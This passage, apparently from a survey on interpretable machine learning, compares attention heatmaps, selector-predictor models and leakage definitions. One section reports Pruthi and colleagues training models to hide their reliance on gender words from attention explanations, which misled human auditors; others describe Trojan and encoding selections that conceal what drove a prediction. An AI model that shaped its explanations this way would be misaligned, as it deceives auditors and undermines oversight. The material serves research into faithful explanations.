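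The design allows a mask that can switch off the less relevant experts, but the experiments used four experts per feature and kept all four active. Every feature also adds a term to every prediction, so the gated model was not sparse as tested.

### What each design displays

Suppose a lender's model uses four features (income, debt, missed payments and years in the current job) and predicts a 0.68 chance that an applicant will repay. With invented numbers, the displays might look like this:

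| Design | Display |
|---|---|
| Feature Gating | Used income, debt and missed payments |
| Group Routing | Finances (income, debt): 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. History (missed payments, years in job): 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| Sum-of-Parts | Income and debt: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Debt and missed payments: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Neural additive experts | Baseline 0.50. Income +0.25 (range +0.05 to +0.30). Debt −0.02 (−0.20 to 0). Missed payments −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05). Years in job +0.05 (0 to +0.06) |

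The designs differ in several other ways:

| | Feature Gating | Group Routing | Sum-of-Parts | Neural additive experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets credit | The selected set as a whole | Each active group | Each weighted group | Each feature |
| Who defines the groups | The selector, for each input | People or a language model, in advance | The generator, for each input | Nobody; features stay single |
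| Can groups overlap? | Only one group | No | Yes | No |
| Interactions within a group | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | None possible |
| Interactions between groups | None | Hidden in the weights | Hidden in the masks and weights | Visible as a range, and in extra plots |
| Cost of one prediction | Selector and one predictor | Selector and the active experts | Generator and up to 20 runs of the backbone | Gate and a few small experts per feature |

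Overlap between groups matters when one feature interacts with two others. For x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃, Sum-of-Parts can credit {1, 2} and {2, 3} separately, but Group Routing has to place the second feature in a single group. Swamy and colleagues suggest either merging the two groups or giving the shared feature its own expert. Merging gives all three features a single credit. If the second feature has its own expert, no expert can compute either product, and only the opaque weights can make up for it.

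The designs also differ in what a user can conclude about how features outside a displayed term affect it. Under the neural additive experts, income contributes between +0.05 and +0.30 for this applicant, whatever happens to their debt or payment record. Group Routing gives a looser guarantee. As long as income and debt stay the same, the finances expert outputs 0.8, and its weight is between zero and one, so the group contributes between 0 and 0.8. Sum-of-Parts has no comparable limit for a displayed group, because a change in years of employment could lead the generator to propose different groups.

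## Attention weights compared with hard selection of features

All four of these designs need a purpose-built architecture. Many ordinary networks already compute numbers that look like a display of credits, because an attention layer takes a weighted average of its input items:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here v_i is the network's vector for item i, such as a word, and the attention weights α_i are non-negative and sum to one. Shading each word by its weight gives a heatmap with almost no extra computation, but the heatmap does not establish that the dark words produced the prediction or that the pale words had no part in it.

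### What an attention weight leaves out

Most attention layers use softmax, so no weight is exactly zero. In a 500-word document, 490 words could each have a weight of 0.001 and look blank on a heatmap, yet together account for 49% of the total weight.

An item's effect on the average depends on its vector as well as its weight. The item adds α_i v_i, so an item with a fiftieth of another's weight adds just as much if its vector is fifty times as long. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), a study of language models, therefore separates the attention a position gets from what its vector contributes to the answer.

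A more serious problem, as with SAP-ViT, is that earlier layers have already mixed the items. Suppose an earlier layer has replaced the vector for word A with 0.3A + 0.7B and left the vector for word B unchanged. The last layer then gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1:

$$0.9\,(0.3A + 0.7B) + 0.1B = 0.27A + 0.73B$$

The heatmap attributes 90% of the result to A, but B supplies 73% of it. In this toy network, we can calculate the true shares by multiplying through the layers. A real network applies nonlinear functions between layers, so its result generally doesn't split into separate shares from A and B.

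### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two premises behind attention heatmaps. Most of its experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so each word's vector can carry information from the whole text. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors.

If attention weights show what a prediction relied on, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each word's input, and with the change in output after deleting each word. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Ranges show how τ varies across classes.

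| Task | BiLSTM, against gradients | BiLSTM, against deletion | No mixing, against gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a model that computes each word's vector from that word alone. Its attention weights agree better with the gradients, which supports Jain and Wallace's hypothesis that mixing information across words weakens the agreement. Some of this improvement is automatic, because they held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, which makes a word's gradient in the simple model proportional to its weight. But when they measured importance by deleting words instead, the gap between the models was similar, averaging about 0.375. Wiegreffe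 and Pinter disputed much of the argument in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) but found this part convincing.

Jain and Wallace tested whether different weights would change the prediction, as a heatmap also suggests they would. They kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but alternative weights highlighting "was" gave the same output. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words in them were strong indicators and moving weight away from those words did change the prediction.

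Mixing information between the words' vectors could by itself make the attention weights this interchangeable. If every word's vector already contained a summary of the review, averaging the vectors in any proportions would give much the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, so the search had 179 numbers to adjust and only one output to match. They also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second explanation does not make the first one false. This argument is fair if an explanation only has to be sufficient, since the beer review "Tastes good, refreshing" also had two sufficient sets of words. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know which words this output depended on.

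They then ran their own tests, which showed that some tasks hardly needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes. They also trained a single model to copy the original's predictions across a whole dataset while using different weights. On film reviews, it matched the original's F1 score, and its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69. So a trained model with quite different attention exists, although its weights were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search.

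Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes (F1) | Film reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights clearly pick out useful words. But the BiLSTM had processed the whole text, so its weights could also bring context into the simple network, for instance by being higher on positive words whenever the whole review was positive. Also, the words that help a second network are not necessarily the ones the first network relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can give a plausible explanation, but that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

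In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to hide their use of certain words. They added a penalty of −λ log(1 − m) to the training loss, where m is the total attention on those words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when the words receive half the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1%.

One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which encouraged models to use words such as "she" and "Mr". The bracketed figures in the table show the attention on the forbidden words.

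| Model and task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, surgeon or physician | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
| BiLSTM, gender from pronouns | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
| No mixing, gender from pronouns | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.2% (0.8%) |
| No mixing, film sentiment | 48.9% | 70.7% (48.4%) | 48.4% (8.7%) |

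The BiLSTM relied on pronouns despite giving them low attention weights, because mixing had passed their information into the vectors of neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to zero after training, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. The model without mixing fell to about 50% in the same test, because its longer vectors for pronouns had offset their low weights. On film sentiment, the model without mixing could not keep its accuracy while giving the relevant words low weights.

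Three graduate students judged whether gender had influenced the surgeon-or-physician predictions. They said yes for 66% of the examples with ordinary heatmaps and for none with the manipulated ones, although both models used gender. An auditor therefore cannot rule out that a model uses gender just because its heatmap only faintly highlights the gender words. The experiment is not evidence that standard training hides these words, since the ordinary model's heatmap did show them.

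### Attention in current transformers

The 2019 experiments mostly used one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, whereas transformers have many attention heads in every layer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that these heads can attend to very different text. When a language model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head concentrated on the distances of his three field goals, while two others concentrated on seemingly unrelated text.

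Averaging attention weights across all heads can give a poor estimate of which parts of the input the model used. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn a coefficient for each head. They remove random parts of the input from a set of training examples, measure how the probability of the model's response changes, and fit the coefficients to predict those changes. For a new response, they multiply each head's attention weights by its coefficient and add the results. The resulting estimates were about as reliable as those from methods that repeat the removals many times for every response.

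Attention in a current model can be good evidence of reliance, but only after it has been calibrated against the effects of removing inputs. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does this for a model that reasons about images. A network with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer gives 1,152 attention values for each pair of an image region and a span of text. The training examples include only correct answers, so the estimates of reliance may be less reliable for mistakes, which users most want to understand.

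In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small language models. Average attention on these tokens increased by 16% and 24% in the two models for which they give figures. Prediction did not improve in two of the four models, may have worsened in a third, and showed mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in the fourth. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of the attention they get. The evidence is thin, since two of the models had only two runs each. They also confirmed the increase only between tokens five positions apart, but measured its effects over 40 to 90 positions.

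The evidence on mixing in image models is stronger. A model that explains a bird's classification by its black bill usually processes the whole photograph, then averages the vectors in the bill region. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call this late masking in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. They compared it with early masking, which blocks attention between parts of the image in every layer.

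For each part, Aniraj and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict attributes from its vector, and measured how much better the right part's vector did than vectors from other parts. With late masking in DINOv3, a widely used vision transformer, the right part's advantage in average precision was only 0.019 for birds and 0.036 for faces. A vector from the wing predicted attributes of the head almost as well as a vector from the head. Early masking raised these advantages to 0.070 and 0.266. Birds' heads and wings often have matching colours, but this does not explain the difference, because it is equally true under both kinds of masking. The paper describes the increase as about threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but the averages over the seven models tested with both kinds of masking are closer to twofold and sevenfold.

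Another test on chest X-rays measured how often the part that best predicted a disease overlapped the area marked by radiologists. In a transformer trained on X-rays, early masking raised this rate from 53% to 62%. In a further experiment, training a system to find the parts and then process each one separately raised the rate from 58% to 76%. But any overlap counts, and this system learned larger parts, so size may explain some of the gain. With soft masks, which let weak signals through from outside each part, the rate was only 28%. Processing the parts separately roughly doubles the computation.

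### FRESH: one selection and a new predictor

Cutting the input before any mixing takes place also works for text. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, do this with FRESH, which has three steps:

1. Train a BERT model to predict the answer from the full text.
2. Score each word by the attention it gets from BERT's classification token in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the heads. Keep either the highest-scoring words or the contiguous span with the highest total.
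3. Train a second BERT model from the shortened texts, and use only this model for predictions.

The attention scores only have to identify text from which the second model can predict; they do not have to explain the first model. The second model never receives the discarded words. Training the two models separately also avoids the unstable joint training used in earlier selectors. The table gives F1 scores, with the better of the two formats shown for each method that shortens the text.

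| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Selector and predictor trained together | FRESH with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment, sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Clinical trial findings | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film sentiment, full reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

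FRESH loses little accuracy on full film reviews, but judging their sentiment may not require carefully chosen spans. People judged it correctly 92% of the time when they read only the spans FRESH chose, and 84% of the time when they read random spans of the same length.

The guarantee covers only the second model. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not readily show why it selected a span, or how the second model uses the words inside it. As with other selectors, discarded words can still affect the selection. FRESH also requires the selection's length to be set in advance.

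A short selection may not be enough when the answer requires reasoning. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained models to answer commonsense questions from a written explanation and the answer choices. Adding the question raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% on one version of the dataset and from 68.6% to 80.8% on another. This shows that a predictor given only the explanation can lack important information, though the result bears only indirectly on extracted text because people wrote these explanations.

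### TabNet: a new mask at each step

FRESH makes one selection and discards the rest for good. Arık and Pfister (2021), in *TabNet*, describe a network for tables that selects features several times, so a later step can use features that an earlier one left out. The mask at step i is

$$M_i = \text{sparsemax}\big(P_{i-1} \odot s_i(a_{i-1})\big)$$

where a_{i−1} is information from the previous step, and the function s_i turns it into a score for each feature. The factor P_{i−1} discourages reuse by multiplying together γ − M for all the earlier steps. With γ = 1.5, a feature that had a mask value of 0.9 at the first step has its score multiplied by 0.6 at the second, while an unused feature's score is multiplied by 1.5.

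Each step in TabNet multiplies the features by its mask and processes the result. TabNet then sets negative outputs to zero, adds up the outputs of all the steps, and applies a final linear layer. TabNet is therefore a sum of terms from separate feature groups, one per step.

Sparsemax sets many values in a step's mask to exactly zero, and a feature with a zero has no direct effect on that step's term. The feature can still affect the term through the mask if an earlier step used it, and even the first mask depends on an initial pass over all the features. Arık and Pfister write that a feature with a zero "should have no contribution to the decision", but this is true only of its direct effect on that step's term.

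TabNet's steps allow its masks to show a feature that controls which other features matter, although the architecture doesn't guarantee that they will. In one synthetic dataset, the eleventh feature determines which of two groups matters, and TabNet's masks highlighted both that feature and the relevant group. Arık and Pfister trained on 10 million examples for this demonstration because the masks were sharper than with the 10,000 used in their accuracy tests.

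The nonzero mask values are harder to interpret, because later layers can amplify small ones. To get one importance score per feature, Arık and Pfister weight each step's mask by the sum of that step's positive outputs. This weighting ignores the final layer. Suppose the first step has an output sum of 3 and mask values of 0.8 for income and 0.2 for debt, while the second step has an output sum of 1 and uses only missed payments. The scores would be 60% for income, 15% for debt and 25% for missed payments. But if the final layer multiplies the first step's outputs by 0.1 and the second's by 2, the steps contribute 0.3 and 2.0, so missed payments account for 87% of the total contribution. An engineer could avoid this error by displaying the steps' actual contributions.

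TabNet needs only one pass through the network, and its feature selection did not obviously reduce accuracy. It reached 97.0% accuracy on a forest-cover dataset, compared with 89.3% for the tree-based method XGBoost, and the two performed almost equally on three customer datasets.

### Encoding each group separately

You and colleagues also use attention to choose and weight the groups in Sum-of-Parts, but the backbone encodes each masked input separately.

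Suppose Sum-of-Parts puts words A and B from the earlier example into separate groups with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The backbone encodes A with B masked, so A's vector can no longer be 0.3A + 0.7B. The weight of 0.9 therefore multiplies a prediction made without B's value, and the prediction from B's group gets a weight of only 0.1. B can still affect whether A is included in a group.

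## What the choice of groups can hide

Masking before encoding keeps B's value out of A's prediction. Designers of selector-predictor models often conclude from this kind of isolation that the displayed selection is faithful by construction. Their argument has three steps:

1. The predictor receives only the selected features.
2. Therefore the output depends only on the selected features.
3. Therefore the selection explains the output.

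Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, observe that researchers working on text models accept a selection as faithful once they can prove the first statement. The second statement follows from the first if the selection is the same for every input, as in a trained group lasso, but not if a selector reads the whole input. As in the loan example, a feature that the selector reads but does not pass on can change which values get through, and so change the output.

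This gap undermines the conclusion Swamy and colleagues want InterpretCC's users to draw, which is that the model used nothing outside the display. In an extreme version of their Group Routing design, the finances expert could output 0.9 for everyone and the history expert 0.1 for everyone, while the discriminator opens one of the two gates based on the full application. For an approved applicant, the display would show "Finances: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9". Yet the 0.9 would not depend on the applicant's income or debt, and missed payments may have determined the result through the discriminator's choice of gate. The architecture allows this, though there is no evidence that trained InterpretCC models behave this way.

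### Selections that carry the answer

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case, in which the number of selected words encodes the prediction. An ordinary black-box classifier reads a whole film review. The selector keeps the first word if the classifier labels the review positive, and the first two words if it labels the review negative. A predictor then learns to reproduce the label from the selected words, which only requires counting them. The finished model can be as accurate as the black box, even though all it shows as the reason for a positive label is the review's first word, which might be "The".

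Anyone would notice that, so Zheng and colleagues disguise it. The selector keeps the three most positive words when the prediction is positive and the three most negative words when it is negative. They train a new network to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule, so there is no separate classifier to find. Suppose a review calls a film beautiful, moving, superb, slow, dull and pointless. The model will display three words that fit its prediction, whether positive or negative, but those words will give no hint of what determined it.

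Jacovi and Goldberg call this hidden chain predict-select-predict. The selector makes a prediction, then chooses features that will lead the predictor to the same answer. In one of their examples, a model has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. A reviewer likes a film about Iran's history but is disappointed that it is short. The selector predicts a negative review because of "Iran" and passes on only "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. Training could encourage this if the selector were also trained to choose the words that people mark as reasons, since people tend to avoid giving a country's name as a reason.

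The predictor in this example uses the ordinary meaning of "disappointed", and Jacovi and Goldberg call the component that controls the predictor a dominant selector. They use the term Trojan explanation for cases like the word-counting model, where the selection encodes the answer in a way a user would not expect.

The usual training objective favours selectors that encode the class in their choice of features. Jethani and colleagues consider a selector and a predictor trained together, with a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. They prove that if the features determine the class exactly, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. In the proof, the selector classifies the input and signals the class by which feature it selects. For handwritten digits, it could recognize a 7 from the whole image and keep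 only the seventh pixel, and the predictor could learn that the presence of this pixel means 7, whatever its value. A further lemma covers uncertain outcomes, where each mask, or set of selected features, can stand for a different list of class probabilities. Twenty features allow more than a million masks.

L2X came close to this solution in practice. It classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly with one selected pixel per image. To measure how much the pixel values had contributed, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with random pixels hidden. The random masks carry no information about the digit, so EVAL-X cannot learn a code from them.

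| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X trained jointly, as a control | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, EVAL-X does little better than guessing among ten digits. The middle rows are less clear because EVAL-X was trained on images with about half their pixels, so some of the drop may come from its lack of training on very sparse images.

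Jacovi and Goldberg looked for traces of codes in trained text models by predicting each model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. On IMDB film reviews, their predictions were right 69% of the time for a selector-predictor model from 2016 and 54% for FRESH, against 50% for guessing. On news topics, they were right 35% to 42% of the time for three models, against 25% for guessing. The news result is weaker than it looks, because a mask also reveals the text's length. Length and simple counts of capitals and punctuation in the full articles predicted 41% of the decisions. On IMDB, the same measures predicted only 51%, so length is a less likely explanation there. Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that a trace in the mask does not prove that the predictor uses it.

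Users might spot a hidden decision if they could learn how a selector works. Zheng and colleagues tested this by replacing single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, keeping only the cases where the model's prediction stayed the same. The selection still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. In the less stable model, 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples and then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

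### Two definitions of leakage

A selection S leaks no information about the label y if

$$p(y \mid x_S = a,\; S \text{ selected}) = p(y \mid x_S = a)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given the selected values. The left-hand side is the probability of the label given both those values and the fact that the selector chose S for this input. If the two differ, the choice of S carries information about the label beyond what the values provide.

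Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example with two independent coin flips, x₁ and x₂, whose sum is the label:

| x₁ | x₂ | Display | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Each display corresponds to only one sum, so a predictor can always be right even though it receives less than one feature on average. The value x₁ = 1 alone leaves sums of 1 and 2 equally likely, but the selector shows x₁ = 1 only when the sum is 2, so the choice to show it reveals the sum.

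Oosterhuis and colleagues also rule out feature leakage, in which the selection reveals something about the unselected features that the selected values do not. They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features it contains. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, require only the condition on the label, and they call a selection that violates it "encoding".

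The two definitions give different results for a lender whose selector passes on an applicant's salary if the application number is even and their savings if it is odd. The selection is not encoding, because the application number has nothing to do with repayment and so the choice adds no information about the label. It does have feature leakage, because the display reveals whether the number is even. The stricter definition, which rules out feature leakage, is better for judging what the model relied on, because an applicant with a high salary and no savings might get the loan or not depending on the application number, which the display doesn't show.

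Under the stricter definition, the second step of the argument from construction becomes valid for any selector that makes no random choices. If no unselected feature can affect the selection, changing those features leaves the selection and the selected values the same, so the output stays the same too. The selected set is then a robust sufficient reason, at least across the inputs that can occur in the data.

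Puli and colleagues ask whether the displayed values account for how well a selection predicts the label. Their first example is a selector that shows a patient's height if the full record points to pneumonia, and hair colour if it points to a cold. They also analyse a subtler case with three coin flips, a, b and c. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The selector uses c to choose which of a and b to show, picking the one the label is more likely to match, but never shows c. If we know only that a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. If we also know that the selector chose a, the probability rises to 0.9. Coin c plays the role that troponin played for patients with chest pain.

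EVAL-X exposes the single-pixel code but can miss this kind of leakage. Given a = 1, its evaluator predicts a label of 1 with 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time, because the selector shows a only when the label tends to copy it. Puli and colleagues prove that the selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never leaks. But in this example, reaching that score takes two coins, such as c and the one that the label tends to copy. When only one coin can be shown, the leaky selector scores higher than a non-leaking selector that always shows c. A similar problem appeared in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), where selections of words from film reviews scored too well for EVAL-X to flag them, even though the only information they used from the model was its predicted labels.

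Puli and colleagues' score, STRIPE-X, builds on a measure of how much the selection reveals about the label once the selected values are known. This measure is zero exactly when a selection is not encoding, and it is about 0.15 bits in the coin example. They prove that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding selection above every encoding one. Under this strict standard, always showing hair colour oddly outranks the selector that shows the right coin 100% of the time but leaves out c, because always showing hair colour is not encoding.

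### Random masks, random fillers and a blind start

REAL-X, the fix proposed by Jethani and colleagues, prevents the predictor from learning a code. During training, each feature has an even chance of being shown to the predictor, whatever the input contains. The selector learns to choose a few features from which this predictor does well. Keeping the seventh pixel for every 7 would gain the selector nothing, because that pixel was equally likely to be present for every digit when the predictor was trained.

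The predictor must work with any subset of features, but its training rarely includes small ones. With 784 pixels, a random mask usually keeps about 360 to 420, while a readable display might keep 50. Ellinson and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains why REAL-X predicts less accurately in their tests.

The Hide&Seek model trains the selector and predictor together but replaces each missing feature with a value drawn at random from the data. In the café example, if missing temperatures were left blank, the selector could leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor could learn that a blank means warm. With Hide&Seek, a warm day might be given a reading of 12°C instead, so the predictor would have no blank to interpret.

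Ellinson and colleagues prove that, when hidden features are left blank, a selector that hides a feature in one range of its values does better than one that always shows it, whenever the feature matters only through the range it falls in, such as above or below 20°C. If the selector hides temperature only on warm days, the predictor can infer from the blank that the day is warm. The predictions stay the same, and the display is one feature shorter on those days. The selector can hide the feature this way for at least the share of inputs that fall in the most common range.

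They tested the methods on synthetic data with eleven features. The sign of the eleventh, which they call the switch feature, determines which of two formulas gives the label's probabilities. The sign is positive half the time, so a selector can leave out the switch feature for half of the inputs without losing accuracy. The table shows how often each method selected the switch feature.

| Method | Inputs for which it selected the switch feature |
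|---|---|
| INVASE | about 51% |
| L2X | about 58% |
| REAL-X | 100% |
| Hide&Seek | 100% |

INVASE's result is close to the predicted half, and the switch feature accounts for nearly all of its omissions. It found 83% to 90% of the relevant features, depending on the dataset, and adding the switch feature back would raise this to at least 99.8%. The result for L2X is harder to interpret because Ellinson and colleagues had it pick five of the eleven features, so it would have included the switch about 45% of the time by guessing.

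Hide&Seek could still leak despite its perfect score. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible if the masks contained only zeros and ones and the fillers were drawn to be consistent with the selected values. The model they tested meets neither condition. It blends each feature with its filler instead of choosing one or the other, and it draws each filler separately. A feature counts as important if its mask value is above 0.5, so the display could omit a feature whose value still makes up 40% of the blend that the predictor receives.

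Even the idealized argument has a gap, because it treats the selected set as fixed, while a real selector chooses the set after reading the values. Let x₁ be a coin flip unrelated to the label, and suppose the selector can work out the label from the other features. If the label is 1, the selector keeps x₁ when it is 1 and replaces it with random filler when it is 0. If the label is 0, it does the opposite. When the label is 1, the predictor receives a 1 three-quarters of the time: half the time because the selector kept x₁, and a quarter of the time because the random filler was 1. The predictor can therefore guess the label correctly 75% of the time from an irrelevant feature. In the switch test, this code would probably have used more features than honest selection, so there was little to push training toward it.

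Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it leaks. They tested selectors on a problem with ten binary features, small enough to calculate the lowest error that any leakage-free selector could reach with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all had errors below that limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from about two features, although the formula for the label uses all ten.

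Both findings about REAL-X can be correct. The switch test checks only whether the selector includes one particular feature. REAL-X's predictor cannot learn an arbitrary code, but its selector still reads the whole input and can pick values that lead the predictor to the right answer. In the coin example, the selector could show a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and a predictor trained on random masks would be right 90% of the time. Training on random masks prevents the word-counting kind of code but does not prevent a dominant selector.

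Oosterhuis and colleagues prevent this by restricting which values the selector can use. Their method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden and chooses the first one without using any values, so that choice cannot depend on the input. Each later choice depends only on the values already revealed, and SUWR can never hide a feature again. For the café, it could reveal the temperature first and then the relevant sales. Any feature that influences the selection is therefore displayed. On synthetic data of the same kind as Ellinson and colleagues', SUWR always selected the switch feature, and it predicted at least as well as L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X on all six datasets.

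The blind start suits a table in which one column usually matters, but it is awkward for photographs because a leakage-free model searching for a beagle would have to display every patch it examined, including those that turned out to be grass.

### What a probe of the masks can miss

The Sum-of-Parts generator processes the whole photograph before proposing any groups, so the argument from construction fails here too. The frozen backbone gives some protection because it was trained before the generator and cannot adapt to a code that the generator might embed in its choice of groups. The group selector is trained alongside the generator and could respond to the pattern of blank patches. But it only sets the weights used to average the group predictions, so the result for each class must lie between the lowest and highest group predictions for that class.

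A dominant generator is still possible. It could recognize a beagle from the whole image and then pass on whichever patches most reliably make the backbone predict "beagle".

You et al. tested whether the masks reveal the label by training a separate network to predict it from the masks alone. On ImageNet-S, this probe was right 0.10% of the time for Sum-of-Parts, no better than guessing. It was right 13.40% of the time for FG-F and 10.66% for AGI-F, two of the converted post-hoc methods. You et al. conclude that the Sum-of-Parts groups do not leak information about the label.

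The result is good evidence against a simple code, such as a particular arrangement of patches for each class. It does not rule out leakage as defined above, which is about what the mask adds once the values are known. In the coin example, the mask reveals only c, which by itself is unrelated to the label. A probe of the masks would therefore score 50%, the same as guessing, even though adding the mask to the known values raises the probability of the right label from 0.7 to 0.9. A generator could also use some part of a photograph to decide which other patches to show, and a probe of the masks alone would not detect this.

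A probe may also fail because it is too weak. You et al. report that the Sum-of-Parts groups overlap with the labelled objects more than FG-F's groups do. An object's outline usually gives some clue to what it is, so it is a little surprising that the probe learned nothing from the Sum-of-Parts groups. For the same reason, FG-F's 13.40% is weaker evidence of a hidden code, since a fish-shaped mask can identify a fish without one.

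### Contributions that depend on the other groups

A group's contribution can mislead even if the masks reveal nothing. Sparsemax makes the weights sum to one, so each group's weight depends on the other groups' scores. The three groups in the earlier example had scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, predictions of 2, −1 and 4, and weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which gave an output of 0.95. The table shows the effect of removing one group and either keeping the other weights the same or recomputing them.

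| Group removed | Its contribution | Output with the other weights unchanged | Output with the weights recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | −0.35 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.35 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Removing group 2 raises the output from 0.95 to 2, because group 1 then gets all the weight. That rise is three times what a user might expect from the display, which shows a contribution of −0.35 for group 2. If group 1 is removed instead, group 3, which had no weight before, gets a weight of 0.1 and adds 0.4 to the output.

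The sign of a contribution can also mislead. In the lender's model at the start, the finances group predicted 0.8 with a weight of 0.7, and the history group predicted 0.4 with a weight of 0.3, so the output was 0.68. The display shows the history group's contribution as +0.12. But if the weights have to sum to one, removing that group gives the finances group all the weight, and the output rises to 0.80. The history group was therefore lowering the applicant's score by 0.12, even though its contribution was positive. Showing each group's prediction next to its weight would help, because a user could see that the history group's prediction of 0.4 is below the output of 0.68.

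The contributions still accurately record the sum, but they don't show what the model would have predicted without the group.

### The defence of a sufficient summary

A doctor may not need to know why a model picked two test results out of forty. If those two results are enough to support the prediction, the doctor can check that the readings are correct, judge whether they justify the predicted risk, and notice if the model left out an important result. On this view, a selection is a useful summary of sufficient evidence even if the selector is opaque. Swamy and colleagues defend their opaque discriminator on similar grounds.

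Jacovi and Goldberg accept part of this defence but distinguish between selections that are summaries and selections that are evidence. A summary picks out the important information before any decision is made, while evidence supports a decision already made. They argue that current selector-predictor models guarantee neither, since a selector trained on the task may make a hidden decision first, and nothing ensures that its selection supports that decision in the way a user would assume.

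Predict-select-verify is an alternative that aims openly for evidence. A model first makes its prediction from the full input. A selector then looks for a subset of the input, and the same model has to make the same prediction from that subset alone. Because the selector runs after the prediction is made, it cannot influence the prediction or reduce accuracy. The method guarantees that the subset is sufficient for that model to make the prediction, but not that it includes everything the model used.

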